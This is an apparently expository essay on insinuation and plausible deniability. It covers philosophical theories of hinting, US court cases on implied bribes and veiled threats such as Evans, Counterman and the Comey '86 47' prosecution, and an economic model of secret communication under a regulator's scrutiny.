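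An officer might disbelieve the driver's denial but write only a ticket. A questionnaire about meaning or blame would then record the denial as a failure, even though the driver had avoided arrest.

Some experiments ask about deniability more directly. Sternau and colleagues asked how deniable a meaning was, and Chakroff and colleagues asked whether a speaker would escape blame. Both had participants predict whether a denial they had not heard would succeed. Those predictions may explain why people choose to hint, since speakers also choose their words before anyone accuses them, but the predictions are weaker evidence that hinting works.

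### Predictions tested in behaviour and in stories

Behaviour in the money game supports the central claims of the strategic speaker theory. Speakers were vaguer when someone who could punish them was listening, the intended hearers usually acted on the hint, and vague messages drew less punishment. The evidence that speakers adjust to the odds of meeting an honest officer still comes from 23 students whom Lee and Pinker asked to imagine a road trip. So does the evidence that honest officers need more certainty than corrupt ones before they act.

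The claim that a transparent hint leaves doubts about what each side knows is also based on participants' judgements about characters in stories. The loudspeaker experiments tested common knowledge through participants' own choices, but did not include hints.

A modified money game could test deniability more directly. The cop could accuse the schemer, the schemer could deny the charge, and a panel that had seen only the message could decide whether the fine was justified. The cop would pay a penalty for every fine the panel overturned. The strategic theory would predict that as this penalty rose, the cop would impose fewer fines for vague messages, even if the cop remained just as sure what the schemer meant.

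## What a speaker who insinuates can be held to

Barbara, a white estate agent, is showing a house in an expensive suburb to Dan and Jasmine, a Black couple with no children. She says they might be more comfortable in Ashwood, a historically Black town nearby, which she calls "a more transitional neighborhood". Dan asks whether she means because they are Black. Barbara replies that she never said that, and that she only meant the suburb is full of families with young children, so the couple might find few people to socialise with.

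Dan doesn't believe Barbara, but his position is weaker than if she had told him plainly that Black buyers belonged elsewhere. Her remark is an insinuation because she conveyed a risky message without stating it and was ready to deny it if challenged. The scene combines two versions of an example from Elisabeth Camp's *Insinuation, Common Ground, and the Conversational Record* (2018). Philosophers disagree about what protects Barbara and how far that protection extends.

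### Communicating off the record

The common ground of a conversation is the information participants take for granted and expect each other to take for granted. Grice introduced the term to the study of language use in his 1967 lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. The conversational record is the public, trackable list of what each speaker has committed to. When people talk openly, the common ground and the record usually change together. If Barbara had stated her view of Black buyers, Dan would have learned it and she would have been answerable for it.

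Camp (2018) argues that insinuation separates the common ground from the conversational record, because it changes what people believe without adding to the record. The insinuated message can even enter the common ground when the hearer lets the conversation continue on the assumption that the speaker meant it (Camp, *Just saying, just kidding*). But the record of Barbara's conversation still contains only a suggestion about Ashwood.

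Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Stating and Insinuating* (2012) that a speaker vouches for what she states but not for what she hints at, because nobody can establish that she meant the hint. Interpreting it depends on her private intentions, and lies about those "may be suspected, but cannot be refuted".

Camp replies that people can also back out of plain statements. In August 2016, Donald Trump called Barack Obama the founder of ISIS and insisted, when asked, that he meant it. After criticism, he said he had been sarcastic. This is a problem for Fricker, since a claim to have been sarcastic also concerns a private intention. If nobody can refute such claims, her argument also puts in doubt whether speakers are committed to what they state.

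Camp also argues that denying a hint is plausible only if the remark could reasonably have meant something else. The hearer must be able to reach this other meaning from the words, the conversation so far and different background assumptions. The other meaning must also make the remark at least minimally cooperative. Barbara's denial passes this test if the couple have no children, but it would fail if they had just told her that they had three.

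Ambiguity doesn't help a speaker if all the possible readings are objectionable. A Michigan newspaper reported in 1926 that bank robbers in Detroit had picked up a cashier on the street and asked him about his children and whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to break up his family. The cashier could not tell exactly what they had in mind, but every reasonable reading was a threat. Camp holds speakers liable for what a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to understand, whatever they later say they intended. Courts use a similar standard but demand stronger evidence.

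### Commitments when interests conflict

Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, tried to define formally when a hearer can treat an implicature as a public commitment. In one of their examples, Justin, who is jealous, asks Janet whether she has been seeing her old boyfriend Valentino this past week. She answers, "Valentino has mononucleosis." This is true, and Justin takes it to mean no, but suppose she has seen Valentino.

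Asher and Lascarides restate Grice's principles as rules that hold normally, in the absence of reasons to the contrary. Three of them are:

- Sincerity: speakers believe what they say.
- Competence: a hearer who thinks the speaker believes something should believe it too.
- Strong Cooperativity: someone who recognises what the other person wants from the conversation adopts that goal.

If Justin trusted Janet, he could use these rules to work out her answer. He wants to know whether she has seen Valentino, so by Strong Cooperativity she wants him to know. Her remark about the illness must therefore be meant as an answer, and it suggests that she hasn't seen him. But Justin suspects that she does not share his goal. Without Strong Cooperativity, he can't derive an answer, and her remark should answer his question no better than "I'm six feet tall" would. In practice, he still takes it to mean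 no, and will be justifiably angry if he discovers that she has seen Valentino.

Asher and Lascarides therefore distinguish Gricean cooperativity, which requires shared goals, from rhetorical cooperativity, which requires only that the speaker make the sort of move a helpful person would make. Janet's reply is rhetorically cooperative because it fits the question as an indirect answer. The conflict between Janet and Justin leaves the implicature in place but makes it less "safe", meaning that Justin cannot reliably treat it as public record. Janet can defensibly deny that she committed herself to it.

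They also prove, within their formal system, that participants are cooperative in Grice's sense exactly when their preferences align. A corrupt officer can therefore rely on the driver's hint more safely than an honest one can, because he and the driver both want the deal, though not necessarily at the same price.

*Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier version of their theory, keeps more of Grice's account. It argues that linguistic cooperation remains essential even when people's other preferences conflict. The dispute is partly about what counts as cooperation, since both sides agree that Justin can understand Janet without trusting her.

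### What makes a denial plausible

A full denial has two parts: "I didn't mean to suggest that" and "I only meant this". Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn’t mean to suggest anything like that!*, argues that the second part asks the hearer to reconstruct the context in which he interpreted the remark. The speaker can do this in three ways:

- Add assumptions. A fundraiser tells someone that the campaign is counting on him "to show leadership". When he says he can't afford a donation, she replies that he could also volunteer or recruit supporters.
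- Remove assumptions. A man who has invited his date up to see his etchings says he mentioned them only because they had talked about them at dinner.
- Replace assumptions. A driver who has hinted at a bribe says he was wondering whether he could pay the fine by mobile terminal.

Mazzarella draws on relevance theory, which holds that hearers choose background assumptions while interpreting a remark and stop when its relevance justifies the effort of understanding it. On this account, a denial is convincing only if the new reading also makes the remark worth saying and the hearer could have reached it with about the same effort. Barbara could have claimed that she was thinking of Ashwood's boutiques, but that would be less convincing than her story about families if house buyers think about their neighbours more readily than about shops.

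The setting also affects how plausible a denial is. In an example from Grice, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The professor cannot plausibly deny a low opinion of the student's philosophy, because the letter would then tell the committee nothing useful. The same denial would be easier to believe if he had made the remarks in a casual chat. Mazzarella predicts that denials will seem less plausible when the hearer has asked an explicit question. If so, Janet's position is weaker than Asher and Lascarides suggest, because Justin asked her directly.

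Oswald's *Insinuation is Committing* (2022) also uses relevance theory, but goes further. According to Monaco's *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, Oswald thinks that a speaker is committed to a hinted message when it is much more relevant than the literal one, and that such a hint is not really an insinuation. Monaco objects that this would exclude the veiled bribe from being an insinuation, when the bribe succeeds even though the officer finds the offer far more relevant than the driver's literal words.

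### Deniability as a lack of knowledge

Dan finds Barbara's denial outrageous, so its plausibility cannot be what protects her. In *On Deniability* (2023), Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou instead ask what the denial prevents Dan from justifiably doing. Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, restates their definition along these lines:

A speaker has epistemic deniability for an act, relative to a hearer and a possible response, if denying the act would make it epistemically impermissible for the hearer to treat it as a reason for that response.

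"Epistemic" means that the standard concerns knowledge and evidence. Dan may think Barbara is very probably lying without knowing that she is. In the first version of their account, Dinges and Zakkou assume that people may act only on what they know. Dan would then have no right to file a discrimination complaint, or even to resent her privately. This seems too strict, because people often file complaints to find out what happened. Their final version leaves the standard of evidence open, so a complaint could require less evidence than a punishment.

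They contrast deniability with "untouchability", which a speaker has if, once she denies the act, it would be practically irrational for the hearer to respond in a certain way. The two can come apart when an honest officer considers arresting a driver for a hinted bribe:

| The officer's situation | Epistemic deniability | Untouchability |
|---|---|---|
| He can't rule out an innocent meaning, and a mistaken arrest would cost him dearly | Yes | Yes |
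| He knows it was a bribe, but the driver's father runs the police force | No | Yes |
| He can't rule out an innocent meaning, but he earns a bonus for every arrest | Yes | No |

The honest officer in Lee and Pinker's bribe model is in the first situation, though the model does not distinguish an officer who lacks knowledge from one who only fears the consequences.

Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, asks how a driver can make his offer of a bribe clear to an officer who still cannot hold him responsible for it. He answers that the officer can think a bribe highly probable without knowing that the driver is offering one. Suppose that 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only ten bought tickets. There is a 99 per cent chance that Mickaël, who was there, got in without paying, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that evidence alone. Similarly, a few drivers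 are naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside, and an officer who knows nothing about this driver can't rule out that he is one of them. She can still warn him about the law on bribery, but she is not entitled to blame him.

Lee and Pinker's honest officer could make an arrest with 99 per cent certainty, but Peet holds that no percentage is enough while there is a real possibility that the driver is naive. The rodeo example, however, makes the officer's evidence look weaker than it is, because Mickaël is just one of a crowd, whereas the driver chose his own words and produced his own banknote.

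Peet also rejects the idea that the officer might know about the bribe until the driver denies it. She expects a denial whether he is guilty or not, so she learns nothing from hearing one. If the odds of a bribe are 99 to 1 and everyone denies it, they remain 99 to 1. Even if a tenth of guilty drivers confessed, a denial would reduce the odds only to about 89 to 1, which is still a probability of 98.9 per cent. And if she did know at first, she should arrest him before he could deny it.

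Peet's argument is weaker when a speaker supports the denial with a convincing explanation. Suppose that nine in ten innocent drivers could explain themselves convincingly, but only one in ten guilty drivers could. A convincing explanation would then lower the odds that a driver is guilty from 99:1 to 11:1, a probability of about 92 per cent. Peet accepts that a skilful denial can create doubt where there was none.

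Dinges and Zakkou have a reason for saying that the officer at first knows what the speaker meant. Speakers could deny some part of most of what they say. If that alone kept hearers from knowing what speakers meant, people would seldom learn anything from being told it. Peet replies that this argument assumes hearers can learn from a speaker only if they know what he said, which several philosophers dispute.

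### When everyone knows

Berstler argues that some speakers have deniability even though everyone knows what they meant. In her main example, Lucy glares at her rival Michael in a faculty meeting and says that nobody would ever dream of violating the confidentiality of the proceedings. Everyone understands that she is accusing Michael of doing so, but a social norm against acknowledging the accusation protects her.

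Berstler describes two kinds of norm that can have this effect. Under a "two-tracking" norm, colleagues are courteous on an official track and snipe at each other on an unofficial one, and nobody may bring the sniping into the official conversation. Michael therefore can't reply that Lucy's accusation hurt him, though he could have if she had made it openly. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler compares this to the Cold War, in which rivals who fought proxy battles showed each other that they would keep the conflict limited.

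The other kind of norm protects open secrets, which everyone in a group knows but nobody may acknowledge, even as a rumour. In Berstler's example, everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair. When Mark asks at a meeting how to build rapport, Alejandro mutters that the office needs "fewer extracurricular activities". Mark can't call this an unprofessional joke without showing that he understood it and thereby acknowledging that the office knows about the affair. If Alejandro had mentioned the affair explicitly, Mark could have called the accusation ridiculous.

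Dinges and Zakkou explain such cases as either lingering doubt or untouchability. In a case of untouchability, Michael might stay silent because Lucy controls a grant he needs. Berstler objects that untouchability has no systematic connection with indirect speech. Lucy's control of the grant would protect her just as well if she accused Michael openly.

Alejandro is a hard case for Dinges and Zakkou because his choice of words protects him even though everyone knows what he means. They could say it would be unwise for Mark to reply. But replying is unwise only because the office has a rule against mentioning the affair, and this is Berstler's explanation.

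The roadside bribe is harder to explain with social norms. The driver and the officer are strangers, and nobody would think an honest officer rude for mentioning a bribe. The driver still has some protection, so it must come from the officer's lack of proof. This limits how much the norms can explain, but it doesn't refute Berstler's theory, since she accepts that epistemic deniability exists.

Barbara's case is difficult because both explanations could be true. Berstler hypothesizes that polite American society may keep bigotry on the unofficial track, which would partly explain why people sometimes condemn others as crass for calling it out. To test this, suppose Dan has overheard Barbara telling a colleague that she steers Black buyers to Ashwood. If only his doubt protected her, she has now lost that protection. If a norm also protects her, other people at the viewing will still think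 Dan rude for raising the subject. An experiment could separately vary what Dan knows and what his companions consider polite.

Berstler also suggests that where bribing waiters is an open secret, a waiter cannot openly accept or refuse a hinted bribe. This fits the mumbled requests that got Bruce Feiler his tables in New York. But the restaurants he phoned readily condemned such payments. Under an open secrecy norm they should have avoided the subject, unless the norm applies only among insiders.

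### Whether insinuation requires a plan

On some accounts, speakers insinuate something only if they intend to deny it should the hearer be hostile. Monaco thinks this is too strict. In his example, two boys who love spy films plan to beat up a classmate, Fred. Tom tells his friend that tomorrow they will show Fred "how fun it is to mess with our business". Tom's mother overhears and asks what they are insinuating, and Tom claims they were planning a game. He had not expected a hostile listener, but he was ready to deny his meaning once he met one. Monaco argues that this disposition is enough for insinuation.

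Monaco's other example fits his definition less well. Two gangsters who are alone use veiled language out of habit, which he compares to biting one's nails without intending to. He still requires speakers to intend their meaning to be deniable. Tom meets this condition because he is deliberately imitating deniable speech, but the gangsters may not. The dispute matters more for defining insinuation than for deciding responsibility. By Camp's standard, Tom's mother can hold him to the threat if no other reading is reasonable, whether or not he planned to deny it.

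### What the hearer can do

If Dan had answered "That's not true", he would have been disputing Barbara's literal suggestion about Ashwood. Instead, he stated her hint openly. Camp warns that this lets the speaker reply "You said it, not me" and makes the hearer responsible for introducing the offensive idea. But it also puts Barbara's denial on the record, which Dan can use if he later finds evidence that she lied.

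Dan might do better to ask for clarification first. Camp describes a pedantic response in which the hearer takes the words literally and asks why they are relevant. He could ask what would make him and Jasmine more comfortable in Ashwood. Barbara would then have to explain herself before she knew what Dan suspected. If she mentioned children, he could ask whether she tells white couples without children the same thing.

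A hearer can also refuse the denial, but must show why the innocent reading is unreasonable. Camp discusses former FBI director James Comey's testimony about a meeting in which Trump said he hoped Comey could let Michael Flynn go. When a senator pointed out that these words were not an order, Comey agreed, but said he had taken them as a direction because they came from the president while the two were alone. These circumstances gave listeners grounds to reject the innocent reading, though several senators still preferred it.

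At the meeting, Comey had answered one hint with another, agreeing that Flynn was a good guy to avoid agreeing to the request. MIT News reports that Berstler recommends this kind of reply over calling the speaker out, because it lets the hearer rebuke the speaker without breaking the norms that limit conflict. That advice suits Lucy and Michael, who have to keep working together. It is less useful to Dan, because a clever reply would give him nothing to cite in a discrimination complaint.

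## How courts prove veiled threats and unspoken bargains

Dan had only Barbara's words and his own suspicions to go on, but a prosecutor can also obtain bank records, play recordings to a jury and call witnesses to describe what the speaker did next. This section draws mainly on United States law because the Supreme Court has ruled repeatedly on both hinted bribes and hinted threats.

In *Speaking of Crime* (2005), Lawrence Solan and Peter Tiersma, both trained in law and linguistics, treat bribery, threats, solicitation and perjury as crimes that people commit by speaking. People can promise or request things indirectly, so they can also bribe or threaten indirectly, and courts generally accept this.

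Perjury is the exception, because a literally true answer is not perjury even if it implies something false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the answer was literally true and the lawyer could have pressed him for a better one. The victim of a veiled threat cannot cross-examine the speaker, which is a good reason to treat threats differently.

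Solan and Tiersma also argue that American courts choose between literal and implied meanings in ways that favour the police. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), a suspect told investigators, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer," and the Supreme Court ruled that this was too unclear to require them to stop questioning him. When an officer asks to look in the boot of a car, courts tend to treat the driver's agreement as voluntary, though most drivers would hear the question as an order.

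### Explicit promises and campaign money

To prove bribery, prosecutors must show a *quid pro quo* (Latin for "something for something"), meaning that the official took the money in return for using his office. This standard is hard to apply to campaign contributions, because candidates routinely ask for money from people who want something from government.

The defendant in the Supreme Court case *McCormick v. United States* (1991) was a West Virginia legislator. He had supported doctors from abroad who wanted to practise without passing the state's licensing exams. During his re-election campaign, he told their lobbyist that the campaign was expensive, that he had spent his own money on it and that he hadn't heard from the doctors. The lobbyist brought him cash. Prosecutors charged McCormick under the Hobbs Act, a federal extortion law that also covers officials who obtain payments "under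 color of official right".

McCormick's remark resembles the driver's, since it has little point unless he wants money. But the court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict him without finding that he had promised anything in return. It held that a campaign contribution counts as extortion only if the official takes it in return for an explicit promise to perform or not to perform an official act. Otherwise, prosecutors could charge almost any legislator who raised money shortly before or after helping a donor.

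### A bargain caught on tape

A year later, in *Evans v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a bargain that neither side had fully spelled out. An FBI agent posing as a property developer asked John Evans, an elected commissioner in DeKalb County, Georgia, to help him rezone some land. The agent started nearly all their conversations and recorded most of them, according to Casebriefsco's *Evans v. United States*, a summary for law students. The agent gave Evans $7,000 in cash and a $1,000 cheque made out to his campaign.

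Evans said on the tapes that he had promised to help and would do so no matter how much the agent gave him. Taken literally, this means his help did not depend on the money. He also told the agent to write a cheque for $1,000, which the campaign would report, and to pay the rest in cash.

Evans argued that the whole payment was a campaign contribution. But he reported only the cheque on his campaign disclosure form, and he left the cash off his tax return too. A candidate who thought he had received $8,000 for his campaign would have had no reason to treat the cash and the cheque differently. The jury convicted him.

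The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It ruled that an official commits the crime when he accepts a payment in return for agreeing to perform specific official acts, even if he did not demand the money or otherwise initiate the deal, and even if he never performs the acts. Letting the agent do most of the talking therefore did not protect Evans.

In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Anthony Kennedy argued that the official and the payer need not state their bargain in express terms, because otherwise people could frustrate the law with "knowing winks and nods". An official who implies the bargain through his words and actions is guilty if he intends the payer to understand it and the payer does. Kennedy's test thus criminalizes a hint because of the shared understanding that a corrupt official needs for it to work.

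### "Explicit" does not mean "express"

Kennedy's approach appears to conflict with *McCormick*'s requirement of an explicit promise, but lower courts have mostly reconciled the two by letting juries infer the promise. *The Emerging Role of the Quid Pro Quo Requirement in Public Corruption*, a law review note on the early decisions, found that courts required proof of what the official intended the payer to believe, but didn't require the official to have stated it. *Applying Citizens United to Ordinary Corruption* argues that the lower courts used *Evans* to dilute the requirement that a bargain be specific.

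The federal appeals court in New York explained the difference between "explicit" and "express" in *United States v. Benjamin* (2024). Brian Benjamin, then a state senator, had asked a property developer to collect donations for his campaign for New York City comptroller. The developer said he was already asking the same people to support his charity. According to the indictment, Benjamin replied that he would see what he could do, and later obtained a $50,000 state grant for the charity.

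The trial judge dismissed the bribery charges because the indictment did not allege an explicit promise, but the appeals court reinstated them. An express agreement is one the parties put into words. An agreement can be explicit, meaning clear and unambiguous to both parties, without being express. A jury can therefore infer an explicit agreement from what the parties said and did.

Prosecutors dropped the case before it reached a jury, in January 2025, after the developer who was to be their main witness died. When nobody has put a bargain into words, the prosecution may depend on the payer to tell the jury how he understood it.

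A disclaimer doesn't necessarily protect the speaker. P. G. Sittenfeld, a Cincinnati council member, told a developer who was secretly working with the FBI that nothing could be a quid pro quo. He later assured undercover agents that he could deliver the votes for their project. In February 2025, a divided federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the jury could weigh the disclaimer against the rest of the recordings. President Trump pardoned him that May.

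### What the official must promise

While these decisions made it easier to prove unspoken bargains, two Supreme Court rulings limited which bargains count as bribery.

In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), a businessman had given Virginia's governor and his wife loans and gifts worth about $175,000, and the governor had arranged meetings and hosted an event for him. The court held that arranging a meeting, calling another official or hosting an event is not by itself an "official act". The official must decide or act on a specific question before the government, or agree to do so. He can also break the law by pressing another official to act. The court added that the agreement need not be explicit.

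*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned the mayor of Portage, Indiana, who received $13,000 from a company that had sold the city rubbish trucks. The court held that the federal law used to convict him covers bribes, which the parties agree on before the official acts, but not rewards arranged afterwards.

These limits can help an official who hints. "I'll see what I can do" might promise a vote, which is an official act, or only a phone call to introduce the donor to someone. Prosecutors must use other evidence to show what the official was offering, and when. The limits help the driver much less. He wants the officer to decide not to write a ticket, and he makes his offer before that decision. In *Snyder*'s terms, his payment would be a reward only if he had first mentioned money after the officer let him go.

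### When words become a threat

The First Amendment doesn't protect "true threats", which the Supreme Court distinguishes from jokes and exaggeration. *Watts v. United States* (1969) concerned an 18-year-old who said at a political rally that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was "L.B.J.", President Lyndon Johnson. The court reversed his conviction for threatening the president. It concluded that he was only using crude hyperbole to oppose the president, noting that the remark was conditional, that he made it during a political debate and that his listeners laughed.

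Context was also decisive in *Virginia v. Black* (2003), which concerned cross burning. The court defined true threats as serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence, and said that a speaker can make one without planning to carry it out. It held that states may ban cross burning intended to intimidate, but rejected a Virginia rule that let juries infer this intent from the burning alone. A cross burned on a Black family's lawn may convey something different from one burned at a Ku Klux Klan rally in a private field.

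Neither case settled what the speaker must have been thinking. Anthony Elonis had posted violent fantasies about his estranged wife on Facebook, some of them as rap lyrics, and said he was exercising his freedom of speech. One post adapted a comedy routine in which the performer repeatedly says he wants to kill someone while explaining that it is illegal to say so. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the court held that prosecutors could not convict him under a federal threats law just by showing that a reasonable person would have found his posts threatening, but it did not decide how much more they had to prove.

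### Counterman's messages

The Supreme Court answered this question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to C. W., a local singer he had never met. She never replied, and each time she blocked him, he opened a new account.

Many of Counterman's messages to C. W. would have been ordinary between friends, such as an offer to bring her something from the shop. Others suggested that he was watching her, as when he asked whether she had been in a white Jeep. The angriest included "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" and "You're not being good for human relations. Die." None of these literally says that he would hurt her. But they came from a stranger who kept evading her blocks and claimed to have seen her. They made her afraid to walk alone, and she cancelled some performances.

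Prosecutors had no evidence beyond Counterman's own claims that he had followed her, and relied on the messages. Colorado law asked only whether a reasonable person would have found them threatening, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the First Amendment also requires proof that the speaker had some understanding of how his words might come across. It chose recklessness as the minimum:

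| Mental state | What the speaker thinks about his words | Enough for a conviction? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants people to take them as a threat | Yes |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that people will | Yes |
| Recklessness | He is aware of a substantial risk that they will, and goes ahead | Yes |
| Negligence | He isn't aware of the risk, but should be | No |

The majority accepted that this rule would let some threatening speakers go free because prosecutors couldn't prove what they were thinking. It still thought the rule was justified because, without it, people who feared prosecution for a misunderstanding would avoid harmless remarks too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough in a stalking case like this one, but would have required intent or knowledge for threats more generally. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented and defended the reasonable-person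 test.

Under *Counterman*, a speaker who hints at a threat therefore has two defences. He can argue that his words did not convey a threat in their context, or that he didn't realise they might. The second defence works best for someone who is clumsy or naive. A speaker who chooses vague words so that he can deny a threat later has already noticed that people may hear one. If prosecutors can prove that he planned his denial, the plan is evidence of recklessness.

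They will rarely have direct proof of this, so conduct again matters. By repeatedly blocking Counterman, C. W. showed him that she didn't want to hear from him. The blocks don't prove that he knew his messages sounded violent, but they make it harder to believe he thought a message telling her to die would pass as friendly.

The *Counterman* rule is more lenient than Elisabeth Camp's standard for insinuation, which holds a speaker answerable for an obvious reading even if he missed it. Under *Counterman*, a speaker who doesn't notice that he has made a threat hasn't committed a crime, though he may deserve blame.

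### The "86 47" case

James Comey, the former FBI director, told senators that he had taken the president's hope about Michael Flynn as a direction. He is now defending an ambiguous message of his own. On 15 May 2025, he posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells forming the numbers "86 47", with the caption "cool shell formation on my beach walk". Donald Trump is the 47th president. To "86" something usually means to throw it out or get rid of it, but dpa-AFX's *Prozess um angebliche Drohung Comeys gegen Trump erst 2027* notes that Merriam-Webster also records a rare newer sense, "to kill".

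Comey deleted the post within hours. He said he had assumed the shells were a political message and hadn't realised that some people associated the numbers with violence. A grand jury indicted him on 28 April 2026. The charges include threatening the president and transmitting a threat in interstate commerce (Lybrand, 2026, *James Comey asks judge to drop case over '86 47' seashell post*).

Since the post contains only two numbers, prosecutors rely heavily on its circumstances. The Los Angeles Times' *'No serious dispute' that Comey's seashell post could be read as a Trump threat* (2026) describes the evidence in their August filings, which is less helpful to them than it first appears:

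| Evidence | What it may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes before the post, Comey's wife sent him a definition of "86" | He knew that the number meant something | The definition was "to get rid of or refuse service", with no mention of violence |
| He told his publishing agent that going viral was "not my intention", but that he'd be OK with it if it sold books | He was willing to profit from the attention | He wrote this after the outcry, and wanting publicity is different from making a threat |
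| His forthcoming novel featured a commentator whose words inspire violence | He had thought about how an audience may act on a speaker's words | Whether he thought that "86 47" would have this effect |
| The shells were four miles from where he was staying | He may not have come across them by chance | What he meant by the numbers, even if he arranged the shells himself |

Prosecutors wrote that an objective viewer "could read it to mean 'Kill President Trump.'" But a possible violent reading does not by itself make the post a threat. If it did, the Supreme Court would have upheld the conviction in *Watts*, since a listener could have taken the remark about the rifle literally. Possible readings matter more to the second part of the test, which asks whether Comey was aware of the risk and posted the photograph anyway.

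The defence argues that no reasonable observer who knew the context would see violence in "86 47", and that anyone who did would still recognise it as political hyperbole. Reason's *Records Show the Government Illegally Surveilled James Comey* (2026), which strongly criticises the prosecution, reports that Amazon vendors had offered more than 200,000 products with this slogan or versions aimed at Trump's first term and at Joe Biden. USA Today's *James Comey asks court to toss 'unconstitutional' seashells case* (2026) reports that the conservative commentator Jack Posobiec posted "86 46" about Biden in 2022. Other people's use of the slogan makes it easier for Comey to deny that he meant a threat, just as a driver who hints at a bribe can deny it more easily when innocent drivers use the same phrase.

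A true threat must also convey that the speaker means to commit violence, but Trump's supporters took the post as a call for someone to assassinate him. A call for others to act is closer to incitement, which the Supreme Court limits to speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The seashell photograph would almost certainly fail that test.

No court has yet decided whether Comey's post was a threat. In *The United States' Response in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, the Justice Department argues that a jury should be the first to decide. Comey's lawyers reply that a trial would punish him for his speech even if the jury acquitted him. On 25 September 2026, the judge postponed his arraignment, citing the gravity of the charges and the pending motions (LaRowe, 2026, *Possible Trial In Comey's '86 47' Case Delayed To 2027*). The arraignment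 was moved to January and the trial to February 2027, according to Weston (2026) in *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed*. Two motions that could expose the government's investigation to scrutiny were still pending on 23 October (Roberts, 2026, *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*).

### Evidence beyond the speaker's words

In the bribe model, the driver controls how likely an honest officer is to arrest him by choosing how directly to offer the bribe. The court cases show that other evidence can raise the chance of arrest even if he words the offer well.

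Suppose that the driver's remark alone makes an honest officer 80 per cent certain that the driver is offering a bribe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The officer then sees a banknote sticking out of the driver's wallet. If bribers show a banknote this way 20 times as often as innocent drivers who make the same remark, the odds rise to 80 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. This is just below the 99 per cent that Lee and Pinker's honest officer needs. Suppose that a camera also recorded the driver removing all the other notes from the wallet beforehand, and that bribers do this five times as often as innocent drivers. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 400 to 1, or 99.75 per cent, and the officer makes the arrest, although the driver's words are as vague as before.

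Such evidence can make hinting a bad choice. With the costs used earlier and half the officers honest, silence cost the driver $200 on average. A hint cost $160 when honest officers made an arrest 5 per cent of the time, but it would cost $220 if better evidence raised that rate to 20 per cent. Even if every corrupt officer then took the money, the hint would still cost $205.

The comparison is only approximate, because courts don't define proof beyond reasonable doubt as a percentage. They also prefer evidence about the particular defendant, such as Evans's failure to report the cash, to statistics about people like him. This fits Peet's argument that a high probability of guilt is not enough.

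Undercover operations such as the one that caught Evans also affect the corrupt officer. If he suspects that the driver works for the FBI, he needs to be surer of him before taking the money. Suppose this fear cuts the share of corrupt officers who accept a hinted bribe from 80 to 20 per cent, while honest officers still make an arrest only 5 per cent of the time. Hinting would then cost the driver $205 on average, so he would do better to accept the ticket.

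## Communicating while a third party watches the hearer's actions

A person's actions can expose a private message even when investigators have no record of it. On 27 December 2001, the businesswoman Martha Stewart sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone, shortly before bad news about it became public. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2003), alleged that her broker had unlawfully tipped her off. Stewart said she had agreed beforehand to sell if the price fell below $60, but the SEC alleged that she and the broker had invented this alibi. A jury convicted her in 2004 of lying to investigators, though not of insider trading, according to EBSCO's *Martha Stewart Is Convicted in Insider-Trading Scandal*. She later settled the insider trading charges for about $195,000 (SEC, 2006).

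The economists Xiaoyu Cheng, Yonggyun Kim and Michael Tam use this case to introduce their model in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*. Even a tip that leaves no trace offers no protection if the sale reveals it. Stewart's explanation had the right form because it justified the sale by the share price, which everyone could see. The model shows how much a sender can tell a receiver who must always have such an explanation available.

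### A message that reveals nothing by itself

In one of their examples, a chief executive issues regular public updates while a trader follows market news about the firm. Suppose a regulator can see the news, the updates and the trader's purchases and sales. The firm's prospects are equally likely to be poor, middling or good (states 1, 2 and 3). The news, *x*, is "high" with probability 0 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2 and 1 in state 3, and is otherwise "low". The update, *y*, takes one of two standard forms, A or B.

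The chief executive knows the firm's prospects and has seen the news. If prospects are poor or good, he tosses a coin to choose between A and B. If they are middling, he uses A when the news is high and B when it is low. The trader knows this rule but the regulator doesn't. The table gives the chance of each combination in each state.

| News and update | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | What the trader learns |
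|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | State 2 or 3, equally likely |
| High, B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | State 3 |
| Low, A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | State 1 |
| Low, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | State 1 or 2, equally likely |

The chief executive uses A half the time in every state, so no one can learn anything about the firm from the update alone. Cheng and colleagues use "secrecy" for the condition that each *y* has the same probability in every state. The trader learns something only by combining the update with the news.

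Suppose she gains $100 by buying shares if prospects are good and loses $150 if they are not. After high news alone, there is a two-thirds chance that prospects are good, so she would buy and gain about $17 on average. With the update, she buys only after both high news and B, when she is certain to gain $100. That combination occurs a third as often as high news, but her average gain over all periods still doubles, from about $8 to $17.

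### What the public news can justify

The regulator doesn't know the trader's exact preferences, but it knows that without any news she would keep her present holding. It also knows that if she prefers a larger holding to a smaller one in some state, she prefers it in every better state too, a property economists call single crossing.

In this model, an action is deniable if some preferences with these two properties would make it the best choice given the news alone. Every action the update might prompt must pass this test, whatever the trader's real preferences.

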